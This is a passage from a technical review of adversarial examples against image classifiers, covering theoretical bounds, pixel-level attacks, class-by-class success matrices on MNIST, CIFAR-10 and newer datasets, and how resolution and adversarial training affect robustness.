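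| Box around | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One VegSeed class (average) | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| All of VegSeed | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| One Food-30 class (average) | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| All of Food-30 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| One ResynthDB class (average) | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| All of ResynthDB | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

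For VegSeed, the typical side of a class's box falls from 0.45 at 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96. Part of this rise in λ may come from the method. At 96 pixels there are barely more images than dimensions, and variants of the same photograph resemble each other. Both make the box thinner. Much of the clustering is also common to the whole dataset, especially in ResynthDB, so it reflects what the images share more than what separates the classes.

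The value at 32 pixels is already large enough to disable the theorem, and there the images outnumber the dimensions by about ten to one. If a class fits into a box of volume e^(−λ*n*), its maximum density is at least e^(λ*n*). The guaranteed probability is then at best

1 − e^(−*n*(πγ − λ)),

where γ is the mean squared error that corresponds to the distance ε. This is positive only if γ exceeds λ/π. With λ = 0.80, the attacker needs a root-mean-square change of about 129 grey levels, which is enough to turn any photograph into a plain grey rectangle. With λ = 2.91, the figure is 245 out of a possible 255. The attacks in the same paper typically needed between 0.3 and 2.6 grey levels. At budgets like these the formula gives an enormous negative number, so it neither promises nor rules out adversarial examples, targeted or untargeted.

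Shafahi and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They suggest adding random noise to every pixel, because images that lie on a thin surface inside the cube have infinite density and the noise thickens that surface. But with noise of up to 8 grey levels in either direction, the density can still be about 16ⁿ.

They also proved that extra pixels alone need not make a dataset easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST by copying each pixel into a *b* by *b* block. If every classifier for the original digits can be fooled at some L2 distance ε, then every classifier for the enlarged digits can be fooled at *b*ε, and vice versa. The mean squared error is the same in both cases, because the density rises exactly as fast as the exponential term falls.

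Even so, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks on trained networks needed smaller changes at higher resolution, which this theorem cannot explain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, also says that concentration of measure alone is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples.

### When a robust classifier can exist

Clustering can also have the opposite effect and make it possible for a classifier to resist small changes to an image. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) worked out when this can happen. They scale the images to fit inside a ball of radius 1 and call a classifier robust if, for all but a share δ of images, it gives the correct label everywhere within L2 distance ε. Outside that share, an attack limited to distance ε cannot reach any target class.

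Their first theorem shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has 1 − δ of its probability in a set that fills at most e^(−*n*ε) of that class's decision region. This is because robust images must lie at least ε inside the region, and in high dimensions, the outer layer of thickness ε contains nearly all of the region's volume.

The second theorem adds a separation condition, because two classes with small volume could still cluster in the same place. It assumes that each class *k* has a set *S*ₖ containing at least 1 − δ of its images, and that at most a share η of its images lie within 2ε of another class's set. A classifier then exists that fails on at most δ + η of images. If the sets are entirely separate, we can build it by giving label *k* to every point within ε of *S*ₖ.

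Pal and colleagues give an example on the surface of a sphere. One class lies within a small cap, with a density that grows without limit towards the centre, and the other is spread evenly over the rest. The corresponding theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee in this case because the density is unbounded. A classifier that separates the cap from the rest of the sphere is robust.

The box measurements suggest that real image classes are localised, as the first theorem requires. Nobody has established the separation that the second theorem requires, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues regard checking it for natural images as generally intractable. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists, but their general theorem gives no practical way to find one and doesn't imply that ordinary training will find one.

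### Changing a few pixels by any amount

Shamir and colleagues count how many input numbers change (the L0 norm) and let each change be as large as necessary. They claim that in a network with *m* classes, changing about *m* numbers should be enough to move any input to any class that the network can output. Their argument does not use volumes or densities.

The idea is easiest to see in a linear network. If the network has *m* logits, setting them to particular values gives *m* equations. If the attacker may change *m* of the input numbers, there are also *m* unknowns, so the equations normally have a solution. The attacker can then match the logits of any other input, which makes the network give both inputs the same label.

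A ReLU network is linear only in pieces, so the attack has to move through them one at a time. It starts with an image *x* and any input *y* from the target class. The logits along the straight line from *x* to *y* form a path, which the attack follows by changing only *m* chosen numbers of *x*. It finds its direction by solving the *m* equations, and solves them again at each border between pieces. Every step changes the same *m* numbers, so the L0 distance never exceeds *m*. The steps would add up under L2, so the argument doesn't carry over.

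The path can get stuck if, just across a border, the new equations may lead it straight back. Letting one more number change gives enough freedom to avoid this, so the prediction becomes *m* + 1. The path might also take ever smaller steps towards a point short of its goal. Shamir and colleagues could not rule this out in general, so their result explains what to expect but is not a full proof.

They checked it on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 units and 95.72% test accuracy. By changing only the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images, they turned a 7 into an input with the same logits as an example of any other digit. Many runs failed, but the method includes random choices, so they could repeat it until one succeeded. They found no solution with 10 pixels.

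The assumptions favor the attacker. Inputs can be any real numbers, so a changed pixel may be darker than black or brighter than white, and the result need not be a valid image. The argument does not depend on how the network was trained, so Shamir and colleagues infer that adversarial training should not remove these examples, though this inference also applies to unbounded inputs.

They left open how many more numbers would have to change if every value had to remain valid. Another inequality in Shafahi and colleagues' paper partly answers this. If a region has volume *V*, an attacker can reach it from all but e^(−*k*²/*n*)/*V* of the cube by changing at most *k* numbers and keeping every value between 0 and 1. For an MNIST network and a region that fills a tenth of the cube, changing at most 74 pixels is enough from 99% of points, compared with 11 when pixel values have no limits. As before,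 most of those points are static, and the guarantee extends to handwritten digits only if they are not too tightly clustered.

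## Success by source and target class on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Any reasonably accurate ten-class classifier has a decision region for each class, but how close these regions come to images of other classes has to be measured. Ten classes give only 90 pairs of different source and target classes, few enough to test them all, and several groups of researchers have attacked every pair and recorded how often they succeeded. Most of the resulting source-target matrices date from 2015 to 2021 and describe networks that are small by current standards.

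### The saliency-map attack on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, with a full-access method called the saliency-map attack. It limits the number of pixels that change (the L0 norm) and picks them two at a time. For each pair of pixels it computes two numbers from the gradients:

α = how fast the target's logit rises when both pixels get brighter,

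β = how fast the sum of the other nine logits rises.

The attack selects the pixel pair with the largest −αβ among those with α above zero and β below zero, and sets both pixels to full brightness. It repeats this with new gradients until it succeeds or reaches its limit, without ever undoing a change.

The attack uses pairs of pixels because very few single pixels meet both conditions. In the paper's example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Neither meets both conditions alone, but the pair does, with α = 4.5 and β = −5.9.

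The attack succeeded for all 90 pairs of source and target digits when it was tried on one image of each digit with no limit on the number of pixels changed. Papernot and colleagues then took 10,000 images from each of three parts of MNIST and tried all nine targets on each image, for a total of 270,000 attacks. They allowed changes to at most 14.5% of the pixels, or 112 of the 784. The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time, and successful attacks changed 32 pixels on average. The changes are visible, but volunteers still read about 90% of the altered digits correctly when the distortion was below 14.3%, compared with 95% of unaltered digits.

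The matrix comes from the 90,000 attacks on test images, about 1,000 per cell. The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest targets, and 0, 8 and 9 were the easiest. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to get misclassified as other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. The paper prints the cells as shades of grey without numbers, but the overall success rate implies that about 70% of the attacks aimed at the digit 1 would have succeeded even if every failed attack had been aimed at it. Hard targets on this network took more distortion and had more failed attacks, but no digit was close to being unreachable.

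Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. The harder source-target pairs needed more distortion to move the image out of its source class, but the further distortion needed to reach the target was similar for all pairs. They link this to the network's greater confidence in some digits than in others.

The classifier's confidence in the source class explains differences between rows (sources) better than differences between columns (targets). The attack selects pixels according to the target, so it leaves the region of 4 by a different route for each one. The difficulty of leaving can therefore depend on the target, and the route towards 1 may be slow.

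### The hardness measure

A single limit on distortion can hide differences between pairs that all succeed, so Papernot and colleagues defined the hardness of target *t* from source *s* as

H(*s*, *t*) = ∫ ε(*s*, *t*, τ) dτ,

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average distortion at that success rate. They estimated it by running the attack with nine limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, on about 100 images per pair each time. If success rises from 50% to 100% while the average distortion rises from 2% to 4%, that stretch adds 0.5 × 3%, or 1.5%, to H. The resulting matrix looked much like the one for average distortion.

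The hardness measure works only if the attack nearly always succeeds in the end. The integral covers only the success rates that the attack achieved, so a source-target pair for which it never succeeds gets a hardness of zero, the same as the easiest possible pair.

The paper also defines an "adversarial distance" to predict hardness without running the whole attack. This is one minus the share of pixels that meet the two conditions at the first step, and its averages over 1,000 images resembled the hardness matrix. A high value means this attack has few pixels to choose from at the start, not necessarily that the target's region is far away.

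### The same attack on another digit network

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, ran the saliency-map attack on a different MNIST network. They allowed changes to 15% of the pixels, almost the same limit, but the average success rate over the 90 pairs was only about 26%. The order of the targets changed too:

| Target digit | Success rate (Wei and colleagues) | Papernot and colleagues' description |
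|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | easy |
| 1 | 9.7% | very hard |
| 2 | 66.0% | – |
| 3 | 44.8% | – |
| 4 | 19.6% | – |
| 5 | 19.6% | – |
| 6 | 1.7% | – |
| 7 | 38.6% | very hard |
| 8 | 47.9% | easy |
| 9 | 15.7% | easy |

In both studies, 1 was a hard target and 8 an easy one, but 0 was one of the three easiest targets on LeNet and the hardest on the other network. The results for source digits were more consistent. In both studies, 1 and 9 were among the easiest to move to another class and 2 was among the hardest.

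It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the networks and how much from the way each group programmed the attack. Papernot and colleagues took gradients of the logits because gradients of the final probabilities were less accurate and made the attack worse, whereas Wei and colleagues treat the two as equivalent.

Success rates vary even more between single cells of the matrix than between its columns. The attack turned 94.4% of the 9s into 7s but only 20.8% of the 7s into 9s. It turned 97.0% of the 0s into 2s but only 0.1% of the 2s into 0s. It turned 97.0% of the 1,135 images of the digit 1 into 8s and about one of them into a 0.

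Resemblance between the digits does not explain these asymmetries. The attack nearly always got a 9 classified as a 7 and succeeded less often in the other direction, even though it can only brighten pixels. A bright stroke that closes the top of a 7 makes a passable 9, while turning a 9 into a 7 should require erasing part of the loop.

Wei and colleagues describe a ten-step attack that changed a network's label for an image from "1" to "8". It fits Papernot and colleagues' observation about leaving the source class. The network still labelled the image "1" through the eighth step, then switched to "4" at the ninth and "8" at the tenth. The logit for 8 fell from −507 to −617 over the first four steps, so the early steps had mostly lowered the logit for 1.

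Wei and colleagues then retrained the network for different lengths of time and attacked it again. After one pass through the training data, 8 was the easiest target. After ten passes the easiest were 2, 3 and 8, and after thirty they were 2, 4 and 5. Halving or doubling the size of the network's layers also changed which targets were easiest. The digit 1 was among the easiest sources every time. The order of the targets can therefore change even for one dataset and one attack, although how easily a particular source can be moved may be more stable.

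### Changing one pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, let the attacker change a single pixel to any colour. Their attack needs the network's output probabilities but not its gradients. It uses differential evolution, which starts with 400 random candidates, each consisting of two numbers for the pixel's position and three for its colour. Each round combines the candidates into 400 new ones, and a new candidate replaces its predecessor only if it gives the target class a higher probability. The search runs for up to 100 rounds.

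"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" tested targeted attacks on three networks, AllConv, NiN and VGG-16. On a noisy version of the CIFAR-10 test set, which included images the networks already misclassified, 17% to 23% of attacks reached the chosen target. On the original test set, with only correctly classified images and a shorter search, 3.6% to 6.0% did. These averages are a poor guide to any single image. In one picture of a dog, changing a single pixel could make AllConv output any of the nine other classes, with a different pixel change for each.

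Attacks made networks classify cats as dogs much more easily than as cars. Success rates between two classes were roughly the same in both directions, with exceptions. On the original images, attacks from ship to aeroplane often succeeded, but attacks from aeroplane to ship did not. Su and colleagues suggest that images of one class may lie close to the border between the two classes and images of the other far from it. The exceptions differed from network to network, so they doubt that an attacker could make much use of them.

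In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with newly trained networks of the same three designs. They tried all nine targets on each of 500 test images, allowing one, three or five pixels to change. The last column gives the target they single out as hard to reach with one pixel.

| Network | One pixel | Three pixels | Five pixels | Hard target |
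|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 2.9% | 13.1% | 16.8% | bird |
| NiN | 5.9% | 30.6% | 38.6% | truck |
| VGG-16 | 22.8% | 68.1% | 70.8% | ship |

The three networks were trained on the same photographs, had nearly the same accuracy (about 86%) and faced the same attack, but each had a different hard target (last column). The dataset alone therefore doesn't determine the order of difficulty. Su and colleagues found ship to be a hard target on their NiN network, whereas Wang and colleagues name truck, so retraining the same design may be enough to change which class is hard to reach.

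Some of the variation between classes could be chance. On AllConv, 2.9% of the 4,500 attacks succeeded, which is about 130 successes, or one or two per cell of the matrix. With an average of only 13 successes per target class, a class can easily look hard to reach by chance. The VGG-16 matrix is more reliable because it contains about 1,000 successes.

The location of the pixel also mattered. Wang and colleagues separated each photograph into the object and its background. On VGG-16, attacks that changed one pixel of the object reached the target class 22.3% of the time, almost as often as attacks that could change any one pixel in the image, but attacks limited to a background pixel reached it only 8.8% of the time. Limiting the attack to the background made the hard-to-reach classes even harder to reach.

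### Scratches

Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, attacked a ResNet-50 with 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by drawing lines or curves across the image, usually covering less than 5% of it. For each pair of source and target class, they report the average number of queries (times the attacker runs the network) before an attack succeeded. This average can differ between targets even when nearly every attack succeeds. The results come from 500 images, with 50 attacks on each target class and only five or six for each pair.

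Attacks targeting ship took the most queries, at 4,222 on average, followed by deer at 3,328. Those targeting car took the fewest, at 1,970, followed by aeroplane at 2,004. By source class, attacks on car and truck images took the most queries (about 4,350 each), and attacks on deer images took the fewest (1,607), even though deer was the second-hardest class to reach on this network.

Some pairs gave similar results across the studies. Ship to aeroplane took 704 queries and the reverse took 3,157. Su and colleagues found the same asymmetry with single-pixel attacks. Dog to cat took the fewest queries, 677, and Wang and colleagues' VGG-16 also confused dogs with cats far more easily than with ships. Jere and colleagues suspected that attacks are easier between classes with similar meanings, so they compared their matrix with a similarity score from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The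 score matched the matrix for some pairs but not others, and they concluded that a better measure was needed.

Attacks on CIFAR-10 seem to succeed more often for certain source-target pairs, and ship is a hard target in three of these experiments. But the dataset alone is not enough to predict which target will be hardest on a new network.

The scratch matrix has two limitations. Its averages cover only successful attacks, so a pair with many failures could still have a low average. The attack could also use colour values outside the range from 0 to 1.

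### How much of the variation comes from the attack

A low success rate in a cell may come from a distant target region, a small budget or a poor search.

Attacks succeed more often when they can change more pixels. On VGG-16, allowing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate from 22.8% to 68.1%. On another VGG-16, Jere and colleagues found that the one-pixel attack succeeded on 5.6% of images with up to 20,000 queries, while their own attack, a single curved scratch covering about 39 of the 1,024 pixels, succeeded on 75.8% with up to 2,500. Most of the near-empty cells in a one-pixel matrix are therefore due to the one-pixel limit.

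Poor searches are harder to detect, but sometimes we can tell from the published numbers that a search missed adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues attacked VGG-16 by changing five background pixels in each image. An untargeted search fooled the network on 48.2% of the images. When they searched for each of the nine wrong labels separately, at least one search succeeded on 66.8% of the images. Each of those successes would also count as an untargeted success, so the untargeted search missed adversarial examples for at least 18.6% of the images.

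Jere and colleagues' results contain a similar contradiction. With one curved scratch, their attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 66.3% of the time when colours had to be valid, but 52.2% of the time when colours outside the valid range were also allowed. Every scratch allowed before was still allowed, so no target can have become unreachable. Jere and colleagues suggest that the search did worse because it had more possibilities to explore. An earlier version of the attack, with scratches in fixed positions and a different optimiser, had succeeded only about 2% of the time.

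A weak search can also distort comparisons between networks. When Su and colleagues replaced differential evolution with random pixel changes, untargeted success on the noisy images dropped from 68.7% to 49.7% on AllConv and from 63.5% to 15.6% on VGG-16. Random search therefore makes VGG-16 look more than three times as robust as AllConv, although differential evolution succeeds almost equally often on both.

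The most common wrong label under one attack can be a difficult target for another. Wei and colleagues also tried the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. Its untargeted form turned 69.1% of the 0s into 5s and 6.7% into 2s. The targeted saliency-map attack turned only 14.7% of the 0s into 5s, but 97.0% into 2s. Because the first attack was untargeted, its figures show only which classes the images ended up in, not how often a targeted version would succeed.

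They also tried a targeted version of the one-step attack on an image of a 1. It failed to reach 0, 4, 5, 6 or 9 at every L∞ strength from 0.1 to 0.4, whereas the saliency-map attack turned 1s into 4, 5 and 9 at success rates between 42% and 51%. The two attacks have different budgets, so this does not prove that the one-step attack missed adversarial examples within its own budget, but a reader who saw a matrix based only on that attack could have concluded that these classes were out of reach. *You Only Query Once* (2021) tried every class of MNIST and CIFAR-10 as a target, and one of its methods, YOQO, found no targeted perturbation for MNIST.

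When Papernot and colleagues had their attack darken pixels instead of brightening them, its success rate on LeNet dropped from 97.1% to 64.7%. With no limit on the number of pixels changed, both versions had succeeded for all 90 source-target pairs on the ten sample digits.

Stronger attacks or larger budgets tend to succeed more often on the source-target pairs that have almost no successes in these matrices. For example, Carlini and Wagner's attack always reached the hardest MNIST targets, though it had no fixed budget. On CIFAR-10, drawing four curved scratches on an image made ResNet-50 predict a randomly chosen target 97.2% of the time, again with colours outside the valid range.

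*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier mistook aeroplanes for each of the nine other classes. Bird and cat made up more than 60% of these errors. The attacks used generated images, and the number of confident errors found for aeroplanes rose from 26,077 to 103,491 when the search used a different scoring function. These figures count the errors each search found, so the share for bird and cat does not give a success rate for either target.

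In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examined every source-target pair on their own datasets of seeds, dishes and AI-generated images. They measured either the distortion needed for a given success rate or the success rate at a given distortion. In practice, attacks could succeed on every pair, but some targets needed much more distortion than others. Targets can therefore differ in the distortion they require even when every attack can succeed, and researchers cannot measure those differences reliably with an attack that fails half the time.

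## What changes with resolution, number of classes and adversarial training

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 matrices come from small images, ten classes and mostly undefended networks. Larger images give the attacker more pixel values to change, and more classes give the attacker more possible targets. Adversarial training is meant to move the regions that the network assigns to other classes farther from the images.

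### One attack on three datasets

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their own attacks reached every target they tried. They counted any success, however large the change, so the distances are more informative than the success rates. These are the average L2 distances, with the easiest and hardest targets picked separately for each image (from 100 random targets on ImageNet):

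| Dataset | Numbers per image | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

By this measure, a random target is about three times as far away on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. But the ImageNet distance of 0.96, spread over the whole image, is a root-mean-square change of only 0.5 grey levels, compared with 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 16 for MNIST. The ranking changes again when counting changed pixels, as the hardest target required changing 5.8% of the pixels on ImageNet, 4.2% on MNIST and 2.3% on CIFAR-10.

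Carlini and Wagner warn that results for different models are not directly comparable. The datasets differ in image size, number of labels and content, and the networks differ too. Image size and label count cannot explain why a random target is five times closer on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, since both have ten labels and CIFAR-10 images are larger. Having more labels also widens the gap between the easiest and hardest targets almost automatically, because the nearest of 100 regions tends to be nearer than the nearest of nine, and the furthest tends to be further.

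A weak attack can reverse the comparison. The one-step fast gradient sign method reached a random target 42% of the time on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. Repeating it in small steps raised the ImageNet figure to 99%. The saliency-map attack could not run on ImageNet because its search over all pairs of pixels would take about 2³⁶ operations per step.

### The same photographs at four resolutions

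Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied only the resolution by shrinking large originals of their seed, dish and AI-generated images to squares 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels wide. These images have between 12,288 and 480,000 pixel values each.

The study used four architectures and trained separate networks for each resolution. Three of the architectures, MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50, were pretrained on ImageNet. The fourth was a small classifier on top of the frozen image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP. Each architecture came in four versions: undefended, adversarially trained, with JPEG compression of the input, and with AI denoising of the input. There were 16 networks per dataset and resolution, and 192 in all.

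The attack follows the gradient in small steps and stops as soon as it succeeds. Its L2 budget was 1,000, but two valid 400×400 images are never more than 693 apart, so only the limit of 5,000 steps could end a search before it succeeded. The distortion at the first success is an upper bound on the distance to the target class's region, since a different path might have reached it with less distortion. The figure reported for each network is the MSE within which 90% of attacks succeeded.

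On Food-30 and ResynthDB, untargeted attacks needed less distortion at 400 pixels than at 64 for every combination of architecture and defence. For the undefended ResNet-50 on Food-30, the root-mean-square change fell from 0.9 grey levels to 0.3.

The CLIP networks followed the same trend, with the MSE for the undefended version falling by a factor of 6.5 on Food-30. CLIP resizes every image to 224 pixels before processing it, so a larger network input can't be the whole explanation. A 64-pixel image may give the attacker fewer details to control, since enlarging it to 224 pixels produces only smooth changes.

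For targeted attacks, the paper gives figures only for the network at each resolution that best resisted untargeted attacks. The table shows the MSE, in millionths, at which 90% of attacks succeeded.

| Dataset and width | Untargeted | Average over targets | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, 64 | 667 | 2,550 | 4,170 |
| VegSeed, 128 | 100 | 332 | 450 |
| VegSeed, 256 | 73.6 | 160 | 219 |
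| VegSeed, 400 | 43.2 | 97.1 | 136 |
| Food-30, 64 | 315 | 1,120 | 1,720 |
| Food-30, 128 | 149 | 472 | 746 |
| Food-30, 256 | 86.5 | 253 | 359 |
| Food-30, 400 | 56.6 | 149 | 250 |
| ResynthDB, 64 | 71.1 | 246 | 459 |
| ResynthDB, 128 | 37.5 | 85.1 | 128 |
| ResynthDB, 256 | 6.5 | 16.3 | 24.1 |
| ResynthDB, 400 | 3.3 | 12.8 | 21.3 |

The average targeted attack on VegSeed needed a root-mean-square change of 12.9 grey levels at 64 pixels and 2.5 at 400. At 400 pixels, even the hardest target needed only 3.0 grey levels on VegSeed, 4.0 on Food-30 and 1.2 on ResynthDB.

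Some of the drop comes from a change of network, because the most robust VegSeed network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other sizes. The untargeted figures in the table fall by a factor of 15, but the figures for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone fall by a factor of 5.6. The ResynthDB rows mix three architectures.

The choice of distance measure also matters. When converted to L2 distance, the average perturbation needed for a targeted attack rose from 5.6 at 64 pixels to 6.8 at 400 on VegSeed, from 3.7 to 8.5 on Food-30, and from 1.7 to 2.5 on ResynthDB. With a fixed L2 budget, these targets would therefore become harder to reach as the images grew. The distances rose by factors of 1.2 to 2.3, whereas simply enlarging each pixel into a block, as in Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST argument, would have raised them by a factor of 6.25.

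### The extra distortion for a chosen label

At 64 pixels, the average targeted attack needed 3.5 to 3.8 times the MSE of an untargeted one, or nearly twice the distance. At 400 pixels the ratio was 2.3 on VegSeed and 2.6 on Food-30, but 3.9 on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues see a general decline in the ratio, which agrees with their theorem on targeted attacks, and they attribute the ResynthDB exception to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations. They also note that the absolute gap in MSE shrinks with each increase in resolution, but it would shrink even if the ratio stayed the same and both figures fell.

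The choice of target class affects an attack's difficulty less than whether the attack is targeted at all. The distance needed for 90% success was 16% to 37% greater for the hardest target class than the average over all targets. Carlini and Wagner found that the hardest ImageNet targets were 2.3 times as far away as random ones, but they picked the hardest target for each image rather than for the whole dataset.

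The claim that no source-target pair was "practically unattainable" is based on full matrices that the paper omits for lack of space. The 90% figures cannot confirm it, because each source class supplies only about 7% of the images in an attack on a VegSeed target and 3% on Food-30. The attack could fail on every image from one source class and still succeed 90% of the time overall. The paper also does not define "practically unattainable". Since the attack had no effective budget, a pair that needed a plainly visible change might still count as attainable.

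### Adversarial training and the source class

Some defences stop an attack without moving the decision regions very far. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks still reached every target on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The L2 distance to a random CIFAR-10 target was 0.60 with distillation and 0.33 without.

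Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels, has a larger effect on distance. On Food-30 at 400 pixels, it raised the MSE for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 from 1.7 to 57 millionths, a 5.7-fold increase in distance. Most studies instead fix the budget, usually at 8/255 under L∞ on CIFAR-10, and report robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly after an untargeted attack within that budget.

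Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared a small ResNet with and without adversarial training. At this budget the attack fooled the ordinary network on every image, so all ten classes had a robust accuracy of zero. Differences between classes appeared once adversarial training had made some images safe:

| Class | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
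|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

The adversarially trained network mislabels a third of cat images before any attack. Under attack, it still correctly labels only about a quarter of the rest, compared with about 70% of the car images it labelled correctly before the attack.

The ranking of the source classes is stable. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) tested four forms of adversarial training against five attacks on CIFAR-10. Cat had the lowest robust accuracy and car the highest in all 20 combinations. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that different architectures tended to do well and badly on the same classes. It compared five adversarially trained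 ImageNet networks by how far each class's accuracy was above or below average. The cosine similarity between these lists of differences was above 0.92 for every pair of networks, where 1 means that two lists are proportional. On undefended networks, however, retraining could change which target class was hardest to reach.

Xu and colleagues explain the gap between classes using a linear classifier and two classes with bell-shaped distributions. An attacker who can move every input by ε effectively moves each class's centre ε towards the other. The best robust classifier is therefore the best ordinary classifier for the shifted classes. They prove that its boundary lies closer to the class with the wider spread.

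For example, let a compact class have its centre at −3 and a standard deviation of 1, and a wide class its centre at 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold with the fewest ordinary errors is −0.78, while the best threshold against attacks of size 1 is −0.34. The errors change as follows:

| Threshold | Compact class, no attack | Wide class, no attack | Compact class, attacked | Wide class, attacked |
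|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.78 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.3% |
| −0.34 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

Robust training lowers the total number of errors under attack, but it leaves the wide class worse off than before, with or without an attack.

The measured gap between classes also depends on the attack. Tian and colleagues strengthened a standard attack by rescaling the logits, which gives the gradient a clearer direction when the network's probabilities are nearly equal. On one of their four networks, robust accuracy fell from 47.9% to 23.0% for deer and from 34.5% to 17.6% for cats, but only from 79.3% to 71.8% for cars. The standard attack had therefore missed many adversarial examples, mostly in the weaker classes.

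Attempts to even out robustness across classes have had some success, usually with drawbacks. Benz and colleagues gave more weight during training to classes with below-average accuracy, which raised robust accuracy on cats by about 7 points but cut the average from 48.8% to 40.2%. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a modified training method that made the network more robust overall but reduced the imbalance between classes by only 2.79% compared with standard adversarial training. *GF-Score* (2026) presents a way to audit differences between classes in trained models without attacking them.

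### The labels that attacked images receive

Low robust accuracy means that images of a class are easy to move out of it. It doesn't show where they go. Tian and colleagues counted the labels that one adversarially trained network gave to 1,000 test photographs of cats, before and after an untargeted attack:

| Label | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
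| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Aeroplane | 18 | 34 |
| Truck | 14 | 33 |
| Car | 4 | 16 |
| Ship | 6 | 14 |

After the attack, the network labeled most of the cats as other animals. Vehicles made up 14% of the wrong labels before the attack and 13% after it, so the attack mainly added more mistakes of the kinds the network already made. Other datasets show the same grouping. On STL-10, a set of photographs with similar classes, almost no attacked dogs became trucks, and on SVHN, a set of house numbers, 6 and 8 often changed into each other.

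Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, measured how many steps an attack needed to move images out of each class and how often attacked images ended up in that class. The classes that were easiest to leave were also the most common destinations. This fits a pattern described by Tian and colleagues and Benz and colleagues, in which images move between two classes about equally often in each direction. If that held exactly for every pair, each class would receive as many images as it lost.

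Xu and colleagues' two-class model has the opposite pattern. Any misclassified image from the wide class must be labelled as the compact one, so the class with fewer errors on its own images also receives more images from the other. An experiment by Benz and colleagues on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network may show the same effect. When they weighted errors on cats 100 times as heavily as other errors, accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%, probably because the network also labelled many other images "cat". In their tests with random noise, the frog class had unusually high accuracy, and many images from other classes were labelled "frog". A class's vulnerability as a source therefore does not determine how easily attackers can reach it as a target.

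*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) notes that untargeted attacks tend to push images toward the most vulnerable wrong class. On its adversarially trained ResNet-18, most errors were among cat, dog, bird, deer and frog. If perturbations within the budget can turn a cat image into either "dog" or "truck", the attack will usually stop at "dog", so few cats will be recorded as trucks.

### Targets that look unlike the source

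Even unlikely targets are reachable from some images. All nine wrong labels became more common among the cat photographs after the attack, so each was within the budget for at least a few cats. At least eight photographs gained the label "ship". It is unknown how many more a targeted attack could have changed to "ship".

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) describes targeted attacks between cats and dogs and between cars and aeroplanes. The attacks altered an image until its internal features in a separate network resembled those of an image from the target class. They often succeeded on an ordinarily trained network but seldom on an adversarially trained one, even between cats and dogs. An attack with full access to the adversarially trained network might have succeeded more often. The matrices that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left out would be a better test,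 since most of the networks in their targeted experiments were adversarially trained.

An image's background also affects which classes an attack reaches. When Tian and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the cat photographs with plain white, robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 40.3%. Under attack, the number of cats labelled "dog" fell from 254 to 136, but the number labelled "aeroplane" rose from 34 to 76. They also gave groups of MNIST digits a shared background colour in both the training and the test images. Attacked digits were then mostly misclassified as others with the same background colour, whatever their shapes.
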